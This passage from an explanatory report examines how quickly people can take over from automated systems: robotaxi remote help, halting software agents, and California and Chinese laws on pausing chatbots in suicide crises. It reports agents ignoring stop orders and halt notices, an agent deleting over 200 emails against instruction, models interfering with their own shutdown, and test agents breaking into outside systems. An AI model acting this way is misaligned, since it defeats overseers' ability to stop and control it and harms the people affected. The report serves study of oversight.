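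In a letter dated two days before the power cut, SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, commented on the draft rules with help from the police and fire departments. It asked for monthly figures on how many calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many took longer. Measuring the slow calls as well as the prompt ones would have let the DMV refuse a larger fleet to a company that kept missing the limit.

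The adopted rules instead require companies that test without a driver to report immobilised cars each month. They must state how many minutes each car stood still before a person drove it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, or stopped on rail tracks. They must also state whether several of their cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other, which is useful evidence of a surge. A company that applies for a commercial permit must submit a year of these records.

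SFMTA warned that the draft definition of an immobilised car could exclude one that was waiting for a remote agent, even for 30 minutes. Under that reading, a company's reports could omit many of the stops that a backlog like December's would cause.

If a company breaks the rules, the DMV can suspend its permit or restrict its fleet, hours or area, immediately if there is an imminent hazard. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result. To enforce the 30-second limit, the DMV will probably depend on complaints from fire crews who were left waiting.

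### Is a stopped car a safe car?

The companies say that a slow answer should never be dangerous. Aurora designs its lorries to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a request goes unanswered. Zoox says network delay is not a danger either, because its cars can pull over without help and its agents never have to prevent a crash. This is convincing for a single vehicle that finds a free space at the side of the road, since a stop usually delays the passengers by a few minutes, while a wrong guess at full speed could kill someone.

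The argument depends on the vehicle getting out of the way, and it mainly covers the danger to the vehicle's occupants and anyone it might hit. Fire crews also worry about the people they are trying to reach. SFMTA described a crash on the approach to a motorway, where firefighters found an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and as many as five or six driverless cars stopped close by. The crew couldn't tell whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. In other cases, the city waited up to 90 minutes for company staff to come and deal with stopped cars.

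Police officers reported that some driverless cars don't respond properly to their signals when they clear the road for an official motorcade, so a motorcycle officer has to stop in front of each car to hold it in place. The officers consider it dangerous to stand still on a motorcade route, but less dangerous than letting a car drive into the motorcade.

San Francisco's evidence comes from incidents that its staff chose to report, so it doesn't show how often they happen. Even so, the emergency services have the stronger case when several cars stop together, because six cars can close a street that one would leave passable, and the company may have too few people to move them all quickly.

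The Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), whose bill created the limits, quoted the San Francisco Fire Department as calling the measure "critical first steps". The city later wanted an exterior light on each car to show whether it would stay still, but the DMV dropped that proposal and requires only a cabin indicator that shows when the car is driving itself. A firefighter who has to check six stopped cars through their voice links could wait a total of three minutes for answers, even if the company met the 30-second limit every time.

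## Stopping a software agent in the middle of a task

It is harder to tell whether a software agent has stopped than whether a driverless taxi has. A software agent is a program that uses an AI language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as sorting an inbox or updating a database. The model only writes text. A second program, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the harness, sends the model a request, carries out the action specified in the reply, returns the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. Joshi's own harness allows about 100 of these steps in a row.

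The person usually has to start the handoff, as the 737 MAX pilots had to. The agent gives no signal that it is doing the wrong thing, so its user has to notice, decide to intervene and give a stop command. Unlike a chatbot that pauses for a user's safety, an agent may be changing things on several other computers when the user gives the command, and it has not fully stopped until the last of those changes has ended.

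### Why a stop takes effect late

The simplest cause of delay is an action already under way. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for stopping a program, while an agent was running a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately displayed "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. Timing the halt from the screen would have given a delay of almost zero, when the actual delay was up to 30 seconds.

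In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building AI agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan used small test programs without a language model, each with a dummy action that wrote a log entry when it took effect. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of action took effect after the user had seen the run cancelled. In three of them, the same action stopped cleanly if the developer had written it differently, but a user cannot tell which way it was written.

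Automatic time limits were no more consistent. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's framework rejected time limits on actions it could not interrupt, which is probably the soundest design because developers find out about the limitation before anything goes wrong.

An agent can also start several actions in one step. In the five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand, when one action needed a person's approval, others in the same step went ahead during the pause, though the user may assume that everything waits. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. On more realistic customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so actions rarely went ahead during a pause.

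Some delays come from queues. A harness may pass on a message typed during the work at the next step, or hold it until the whole task is over, when a request to stop has no effect. Joshi also lists an approval request that stays on the screen after a stop, so a late click on "Allow" still runs the action. If the agent has started helper agents, the stop has to reach each of them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares this with older machinery and concludes that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

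An instruction can also be lost when a conversation grows too long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. One harness Joshi examined does this when the space is half full, and another at 85 per cent. Summaries paraphrase, and a short condition such as "don't delete anything yet" is easy to lose among hundreds of emails. Joshi proposes that the harness store standing rules outside the conversation and put them back word for word after every summary, along with as many of the user's own messages as will fit.

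### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and could manage her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had performed well for weeks on an unimportant test inbox. She then connected it to her much larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

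Yue later said, in replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails. According to Tom's Hardware, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on 23 February, in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By the time she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

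Afterwards the agent wrote an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. The promise was only more text in the conversation, so the next compaction could remove it too.

Yue's explanation, compaction, is plausible, but she was not sure it was complete. Before the incident she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, but she thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why two new orders failed. The harness may have held them back until the work was done, or the model may have received them and carried on. These faults need different fixes, and her posts don't show which one occurred.

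Her post gives no times either, so the handoff latency is unknown. For an agent, though, the number of actions matters more than the number of seconds:

emails lost = deletions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to halt)

Deleting 200 emails at one per second takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so someone who ran to the computer faster would have saved many of them. Nobody could have reached it in time at ten per second, when the deletions take only 20 seconds.

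### Asking the model and cutting it off

Yue first asked the model to stop and then cut it off. A request works only if the model reads it and complies, while ending the harness's loop, killing the processes or withdrawing the agent's password works regardless of what the model does.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured both. Agents logged in to a server to check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to issue no further commands and hand back control. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in some trials and as a message in the conversation in others. A second experiment, with a mock task, compared asking the agent to stop with using a harness that scanned every result for the notice and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found one.

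| Task and model | How the halt arrived | Trials in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Server check, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | notice in command output | 0 of 20 |
| Server check, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | message in the conversation | 0 of 20 |
| Server check, Gemini 2.5 Flash | notice in command output | 16 of 20 |
| Mock task, six models | notice in the output, left to the model | 28 of 120 |
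| Mock task, six models | harness ends the loop | 120 of 120 |

The two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt notice, roughly the rest of the job. Their final reports mentioned the notice every time it was sent as a message and never when it appeared in the command output. Even the agents that mentioned it had finished the task first. On the mock task, Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models together stopped in only 8 of 100.

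The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, because a harness built to end the loop will almost certainly do so once it has found the notice. The result does show that nothing went wrong with six real models, and that none of the 60 trials without a halt stopped by mistake. The low scores may be out of date, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are several generations old, but the spread between models is a good reason for a company to test the model it uses. Munirathinam also cites Schlatter and colleagues (2025), who found that some models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, which is a reason to keep the stop mechanism beyond the agent's control.

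Munirathinam counted commands rather than seconds, so the nearest evidence in seconds comes from robotics. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) timed language models that direct a humanoid robot and compared the results with a half-second window for responding to a stop. Three models reached over the internet took a median of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command. A small model running on a local computer took 1.26 seconds, about two and a half times the window. In one run that reprocessed the whole conversation for every command, the median rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it. An agent that works this way responds more slowly to a stop request the longer it has been running. The paper recommends leaving urgent stops to a simple program on board the robot.

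Cutting off the loop prevents the agent's next action but does not stop a command that is already running, as in Joshi's trials. Khan addresses this with a separate gatekeeper program that actions must pass through before they affect anything outside the agent. The gatekeeper holds actions while a person decides and refuses them after a cancellation. In Khan's tests it blocked every late action and added about a millisecond per action. It works only if the developer has routed every action through it, and it cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

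Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. If it is killed while moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in neither. Munirathinam's proposed standard therefore lets an agent take the smallest step needed to leave the system in a safe state before it stops. It is probably best to block new actions immediately, allow a few seconds for supervised cleanup, and then kill the process.

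Researchers have studied how agents respond when users change a request more than how they respond when users tell them to stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six models on website tasks in which the user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request midway. It measures how well and how efficiently the agent adapts, and an agent could score well without stopping quickly.

### How long until somebody notices

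Yue was watching her inbox, but in the more serious incidents of 2026 nobody was watching, and the delay ran to weeks or months. It helps to time three intervals separately: from the action until a person detects it, from detection until the activity stops, and from detection until the people affected hear about it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was slow to detect a problem in its tests of the models' hacking skills but quick to stop them. On 23 July it began reviewing test transcripts, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so detection had taken at least twelve weeks.

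Also in July, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, before OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

The Australian case is the best documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June and reached both public and non-public files. The table uses the timeline from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

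| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team recorded it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From then until they confirmed the weakness in the portal | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
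| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | from 10 September | 9 days |

A faster stop button would not have helped, because the breach happened between about four and five in the morning and OpenAI found it only in a later review of billions of test and training runs. The company told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). That justifies some delay, but OpenAI could have sent a first warning before finishing its investigation, and the agency could then have started checking its portal a month earlier. OpenAI also sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

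Since its July review, Anthropic has tried to stop agents without waiting for a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This should work well for the dangers the classifier is built to recognise, but an agent typing false information into an ordinary web form might not look like it is trying to escape.

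### A stop button with no time limit

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing a system to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The article does not set a time limit in seconds, but it requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

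A stop button also helps only if somebody presses it. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the foot of an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Other passengers walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

A guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, asks only for a mechanism or procedure for deactivation. It suggests no time limit for either of its example systems, an insulin pump and a system that awards social benefits. Omitting a single limit is reasonable because none would suit both. A pump giving too much insulin may need to stop within seconds, and the patient then needs another source of insulin, whereas a wrong benefit decision can usually wait a few hours. But with no limit at all, a provider could comply with a button that takes effect only when the current action finishes.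 Requiring each provider to declare a maximum halt time, and to measure it with an action under way, would close that gap without imposing the same limit on every provider.

A European standard may move in that direction. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on human oversight from the German standards body DIN, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. In DIN's contents list, a clause headed "Reaction timeframe" comes between clauses on identifying risk scenarios and choosing measures, which suggests that a time would be worked out for each scenario. Another clause covers cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, which would include an agent that deletes ten emails a second.

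Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. Of the 1,213 kept for analysis, about 80 per cent involved no stop. Where an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, usually the technical means were missing, not the legal authority.

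Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates hold whether or not the standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the Act only if their makers significantly change the design. An agent that tidies a private inbox would probably not count as high-risk.

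## Laws that would pause a chatbot until a person steps in

A stop button is little use to someone who confides in a chatbot during a suicidal crisis because, unlike the owner of a runaway software agent, they may want it to keep going. Legislators have therefore considered requiring the company to interrupt the conversation and bring in a person.

California debated two bills of this kind in 2026. AB 1988, the PAUSE Act, would have stopped the chatbot from replying until a moderator had reviewed the chat. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, covers children and involves a parent or a crisis line. Only Adam's Law passed, and its final text sets no deadline in minutes or hours for reaching a person. Draft rules in China went further than either bill by requiring a person to take over the conversation.

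### A referral without a handoff

California's existing law on companion chatbots, SB 243 from October 2025, requires the company that offers a chatbot (the operator) to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of AB 1988, the protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

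SB 243 lets the chatbot keep talking after showing a crisis-service notice and does not require the company to involve a person. A handoff happens only if the user contacts the crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these notices they issued, but not how soon a notice appeared after the user's first worrying message or whether the user contacted the service.

### AB 1988: a timer, then a moderator

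Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988 on 13 February 2026. Her first version would have required a 20-minute pause but no human review (BillTrack50, 2026). Her amendments of 14 April would instead keep the chatbot paused until a person steps in.

| | February version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | The chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, gives the crisis line's details and mentions that a pause may follow | The chatbot does much the same, and warns that a second statement within 72 hours will start a pause |
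| What starts the pause | The user repeats or escalates the statement, or makes another | The operator's system detects a second statement within 72 hours |
| What ends the pause | 20 minutes pass | A moderator reviews the statements and decides what to do |
| Time limit for the moderator | No moderator | None |

If a user told a chatbot at 21:00 that they wanted to die, and said so again at 21:10, the February version would have paused the chatbot until 21:30 and then let it resume, even if the user had spoken to nobody. The April version would have paused it until a moderator had read the statements in context, but it set no deadline for that review, so the pause might have ended at 21:15 or the following afternoon.

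The April text uses the word "immediately" only for the warning and the start of the pause, both of which software carries out. From 2028, the operator would also have had to report the length of each pause every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but officials would have had no limit to compare the figures with.

Under the 72-hour window, someone who writes about suicide on Monday morning and again on Thursday afternoon gets two warnings and no pause, and this pattern could repeat for months. An explicit first statement, such as a plan to act that night, also leads only to a warning, after which the chatbot may continue the conversation.

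The moderator would have decided what to do next without taking over the conversation, much as remote staff make decisions for robotaxis. The operator's published policy would have listed the moderator's options, such as ending the pause, closing the account or notifying the user's contacts or the authorities. The moderator would have had to record the reasons for the choice but not to message the user. A moderator could therefore have complied by reading the chat, judging the risk low and switching the chatbot back on.

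The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, examined the bill in *Companion Chatbots* (2026). Its staff asked Pellerin's office whether she would consider adding a time limit for the review, "to ensure prompt attention and reduce user risk". They also asked what evidence supported the choice of 72 hours, and whether the bill could require moderators to have training in suicidal crises. The board voted on 8 May to support the bill anyway, and Pellerin did not amend it again.

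Three Assembly committees approved the bill by votes of 14–0, 16–0 and 15–0, according to the Assembly's floor analysis. It reached the Senate on 21 May and was still in the privacy committee there after the cancelled hearings in June. The last day on which such committees could meet and report bills was 2 July (California Senate, 2026).

*Legislative Update* (Helms, 2026), a memo to the licensing board dated 23 July, reports that the bill died in that committee. According to GovBuddy, a bill that misses the July deadline generally can't proceed in the same session. Because 2026 was the session's final year, a legislator who wanted to revive the idea would need to introduce a new bill. The committee never voted, so the bill's death is little evidence of what senators thought of an open-ended pause.

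### Adam's Law: from 24 hours to no number

Adam's Law appears to be named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI. The law's drafts set a deadline for telling a parent, but not for a moderator's review.

The longest deadline, 24 hours for notifying parents, comes from a letter objecting to SB 1119 by TechNet, a technology industry group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter in its July analysis of the bill, *Companion chatbots* (2026). TechNet was probably describing an earlier draft, because the deadline was 12 hours by July. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) shows that the 12-hour deadline was already in the 28 April version. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the final wording.

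| Version | What starts the clock | Deadline for telling a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that TechNet described | The company detects a substantial risk | 24 hours |
| 28 April and 25 June | The child's account shows a substantial risk of harm | 12 hours |
| Signed on 10 September | The company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | "As soon as practicable", unless the company offers direct access to a crisis line instead |

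The harms that require notice changed along with the deadline. The 12-hour drafts covered several kinds of harm, including financial harm and serious intrusions on privacy, but the signed law requires notice only for an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The company must notify a parent only if the child's account is linked to the parent's, and it may not do so if the notice could put the child in serious danger. It must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.

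A company can skip the notice by giving the child a quick way to reach 988, the crisis line, from the chat or the device. This can be far faster than reaching a parent, because a link can appear within a second. But the child has to start the handoff. If the child ignores the link, they remain alone with the chatbot, and the company has still complied with the law, which does not require it to pause the chatbot.

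Dropping the 12-hour deadline may be less of a loss than it seems. A company could have met it by telling a parent at seven in the morning about a message the child wrote at eight the night before, which is very late for an imminent threat. "As soon as practicable" could be stricter, since software can send a notice in seconds once someone has written it. But like the general duty in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, this wording gives inspectors no figure to check, and a company may argue that a careful decision takes time. Adding a maximum of, say, 15 minutes to the "as soon as practicable" rule would have dealt with both problems.

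The delay also counts only from the company's own decision that a threat is credible and imminent, so a company that takes three hours to decide and one minute to send the notice can say it acted within a minute. The law does make this easier to investigate afterwards, because a company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent under these rules or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. An investigator could compare the time of the first warning sign with the time of the notice.

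California's legislators were willing to set numeric limits in Adam's Law. By default, it limits children to one hour of continuous chat and two hours a day, which software can easily enforce without staff. The rules on notices and usage limits take effect on 1 July 2027. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so some adults may benefit from the crisis protocol too.

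### China and the other American states

China's draft measures of December 2025 required a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. This is a takeover in the sense used for cars, because a person replaces the chatbot. The moderator in AB 1988, by contrast, could have done the whole job without communicating with the user.

The final measures have been in force since 15 July 2026. According to summaries, they require companies to intervene and to contact a guardian or emergency contact promptly. If the summaries are accurate, companies have more freedom than under the draft, because they could intervene with an automatic message instead of a member of staff. The final version would then rely mainly on somebody who knows the user, as the parental notice in Adam's Law does. "Promptly" has the same weakness as "as soon as practicable", because each company can set its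 own deadline unless an authority supplies one.

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) follows 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states, along with three federal proposals. Its table covers the bills that have passed at least one legislative chamber, and only AB 1988 is marked as requiring a crisis pause. Of the 16 enacted laws in the table, 12 require a chatbot to give reminders at fixed intervals, for example that it is not human or that the user should take a break. The interval is usually three hours, and in some states one hour for children.

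Legislators have been more willing to require a reminder every three hours than to set a time limit for human review. This is probably because a reminder needs only a timer in the program, while a review deadline requires the company to have staff available at all hours.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked the leading AI companies to publish timelines for dealing with delusional or excessively flattering replies. Their letter gave the example of responding to high-risk replies within 24 hours. This is the closest thing to a general response time, but it concerns how fast a company corrects its product, and a user in crisis would need help much sooner. On self-harm, the letter asked only that companies publish a protocol for whether and when they would report it to parents, professionals or the police.

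### What is the evidence for a pause?

The case for a pause depends partly on suicidal crises being short. The findings at the start of AB 1988 describe them as moments of acute distress and narrowed thinking, "rather than sustained or fixed intent". If that is right, a delay could help the user get through the most dangerous period even if it solves none of their problems.

The findings also cite crisis counselling research on timed pauses, but without identifying a study in the text on GovBuddy, so readers cannot tell from them how long the pauses were, who took part or whether a counsellor was present. The counsellor's presence matters most, because a silence with a counsellor on the line is very different from one spent alone in front of a frozen screen. The findings also include no reason for Pellerin's first choice of 20 minutes.

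The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, cited research from Stanford and Brown universities in which chatbots gave harmful or inappropriate replies to people with serious mental health problems. It also wrote that timely human intervention can significantly reduce the risk of harm, "often within minutes". The research is a good reason to stop the chatbot from replying, and the benefit of timely intervention is a good reason to bring in a person quickly, but neither shows that the wait in between helps the user.

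A pause with no human contact therefore has the weakest support, and it is all that the February version guaranteed. The April version improved on this by requiring a person to look at the case, but it set no time limit, so the pause without human contact could last indefinitely.

### How fast, and at what cost

Pellerin wrote that "every minute matters" in support of a bill that set no limit in minutes for the moderator. The cases in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of AB 1988 suggest that she was right about some users. One lawsuit concerns a 23-year-old in Texas who talked with ChatGPT for four hours before he died in July 2025. A review within ten minutes of a pause would have taken place during those four hours, but a review the next morning would have come too late. Adam Raine's conversations went on for months, so even a slow review of the early ones could have alerted his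 family in time. Nobody can tell at the first message whether a case will unfold over hours or months, which is a strong reason to plan for hours.

Faster review costs more because it requires spare staff. In its analysis of AB 1988, the Assembly Appropriations Committee listed costs as negligible for the public health department and unknown for the courts, but did not estimate what operators would spend on moderators. As a rough illustration, suppose an operator pauses 60 chats an hour and each review takes ten minutes on average, which is enough work to keep ten moderators constantly busy. The waits below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that pauses occur at random and that review times vary widely.

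| Moderators on duty | Average wait for a review | Users who wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The backlog keeps growing | – |
| 12 | 2 min 15 s | 17% |
| 15 | 12 s | 1% |

Three extra moderators on duty would cut the share of long waits from about one in six to one in a hundred. Each post needs at least 4.2 full-time employees to cover all 168 hours of the week, so the staff would grow from about 50 employees to 63. That is expensive but not unreasonable for a large company. If each moderator had to talk to the user for half an hour, as the Chinese draft might have required, the work would triple and the company would need more than 30 moderators on duty.

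Small operators would fare worse. A company with one pause an hour would still need somebody on duty all night, who would have nothing to review for 50 minutes of every hour. With one moderator, about 11 per cent of its users would still wait more than five minutes. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made a similar complaint about the audits and risk assessments in SB 1119. AB 1988 partly addressed the staffing problem by allowing the moderator to be an "agent" of the operator, which would presumably have let several small companies share one contractor.

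A tight limit can also make reviews worse. A moderator with five minutes per case and a growing queue may clear pauses without reading enough of the conversation to understand why it was paused. The licensing board's question about training is as important as its question about time, because an operator could meet any limit with untrained staff who press "resume".

The time limit would also need a fallback for late reviews. Keeping the chatbot paused would be better than switching it back on, because the user might be in the same state as when it stopped. The fallback should also include an offer to connect the user directly to a crisis line, though they would still have to wait if no counsellors were free.

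### Left alone in the middle of a conversation

The strongest objection to an open-ended pause is that the user may feel abandoned. The bill's drafters seem to have expected this, since they forbade operators to describe the pause as a punishment, a violation or an enforcement action. They also required the on-screen message to acknowledge the user's distress and say that many people feel relief after a short conversation with a crisis counsellor. Kind wording probably helps for the first few minutes, but a user who has told a chatbot about wanting to die and then heard nothing for three hours may well feel abandoned anyway.

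A pause also applies only to the operator's own chatbot, and the user may easily switch to another company's. Even one company can struggle to keep someone off its service. OpenAI banned the account of an 18-year-old in Canada after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI then discovered that she had opened another account. AB 1988 covered threats to harm others as well as oneself, and this case suggests that what the moderator does next matters more than the pause.

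Bringing a person into the conversation can also drive the user away. Jeremy Daum, an expert on Chinese law at Yale, has pointed to the shock of a stranger suddenly joining a private talk. The user may have chosen a chatbot because no human was listening. A moderator who appears without warning during a crisis could frighten the user into closing the app, and the company would then lose contact with someone it knew to be in danger.

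Under AB 1988, the shock would have been smaller, because users would have known from the first warning that another such statement would bring in a moderator. But someone who wanted to keep talking to the chatbot could then avoid the moderator by not mentioning suicide again, or by mentioning it less plainly, which would leave the operator's system with less to detect. A trial could measure whether the warning would reassure more people than it silenced.

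Much depends on who steps in. A trained counsellor who introduces themselves and asks permission to join intrudes less than an employee who reads the chat unseen. A parent may be the best person to help or, in some families, part of the reason for the crisis. Adam's Law addresses this with an exception for notices that could endanger the child, but the company must then judge a family it knows only from the child's messages. That judgement takes time, which is one reason to prefer "as soon as practicable" to a very short deadline.

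### Whose chats would the company read?

To review a statement in context, a moderator has to read some of the conversation around it. People tell companion chatbots about their sex lives, illnesses and families, and AB 1988 would have let an employee or contractor read such passages whenever the system detected a second statement. The bill kept names and other identifying details out of the annual reports, but it did not limit how much of the chat the moderator could read, and it allowed the operator's policy to include notifying contacts or the authorities. A user could therefore lose some privacy, as well as the use of the chatbot, because of a false alarm.

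The number of people affected depends partly on how the bill defined its trigger, a "credible crisis expression". The term covered any statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The operator had to judge this from context, not from keywords alone, which should exclude a student who asks about suicide in *Hamlet*. But "desire" is easy to show, and a user who twice says in anger that they would love to hit their brother might have met the definition. Each extra chat that the system flags also lengthens the queue for users in real danger.

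The second definition, of "companion chatbot", drew the only registered opposition to the bill. The California Broadband & Video Association argued that the wording, taken from SB 243, was too broad. It preferred New York's definition, which covers software designed, marketed or optimised to simulate a lasting relationship. To be covered, the software must also remember earlier chats, ask emotional questions without prompting and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

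Two Assembly committees describe companion chatbots differently. The Judiciary Committee contrasts them with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, while the privacy committee writes that those systems can be companion chatbots too. TechNet also reads SB 243's definition as covering general-purpose systems.

A narrower definition would reduce staffing costs and expose fewer private conversations, but it might miss the products behind many of the known cases. The privacy committee's analysis of AB 1988 lists 11 cases under "harm to oneself", seven of which involved ChatGPT or Gemini. These are largely allegations from lawsuits and news reports, and ChatGPT would appear often in any such list because so many people use it. Still, if people in crisis talk to a chatbot, it is hard to justify exempting it from a crisis rule just because its maker sells it as a general assistant.

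Adam's Law keeps the broad definition but covers only children. Only four of the 11 people on the committee's list were under 18. California law still entitles an adult in the same position only to SB 243's referral notice, unless a company chooses to apply the children's protections to everyone.

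## What chatbot companies and supervised trials do when a user is at risk

California lets each company decide whether and how soon a person reads an adult's worrying conversation. OpenAI has published several accounts of what it does when a ChatGPT user seems to be in danger, and its procedures have changed considerably since August 2025.

In such accounts, "escalation" can mean that the chatbot gives the user a crisis line's number, that the company alerts somebody else, such as a parent or the police, or that a person takes over the conversation in a live transfer. Only a live transfer puts the user in touch with a person straight away. Otherwise, contact depends on the user calling the number and somebody answering, or on the alert's recipient reading it and reaching the user.

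The table shows ChatGPT's responses as OpenAI and its staff have described them.

| Response | Does a person join the chat? | Does ChatGPT stop? | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line's details | No | No | No staff review |
| Alert to a parent | No | No pause announced | Aim: within an hour of the message |
| Alert to a trusted contact | No | No pause announced | Aim: review in under an hour |
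| Referral to police | No | Only if OpenAI bans the account | None |
| Automatic end to a chat about violence | No | Yes | No staff review announced |

None of these is a live transfer. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was considering a network of licensed professionals that people could reach through ChatGPT, and that this would take time. Its May 2026 summary of ChatGPT's safeguards lists helplines and alerts but no such network.

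### A number on the screen

When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain or an online directory of helplines elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Other companies do much the same. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with company representatives, describes responses ranging from hotline referrals to "grounding", a technique for calming someone in distress.

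A chatbot can show a phone number at once, but the user still has to make the call. In an interview with Frances (2025) in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside describes a suicidal crisis as a kind of tunnel vision in which hope and problem-solving are hard to reach. A user in that state may therefore have very little of the initiative needed to call.

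ChatGPT doesn't always give users a crisis hotline number. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT may suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American watchdog Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them needed a crisis response. The older version gave a hotline number in 33 per cent of those cases and the teenage version in 23 per cent. The share of replies that mentioned a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent.

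Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, told KJZZ in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the newer answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance. But showing a phone number is the easiest of these responses to automate, and ChatGPT did it less often after an update meant to protect teenagers.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

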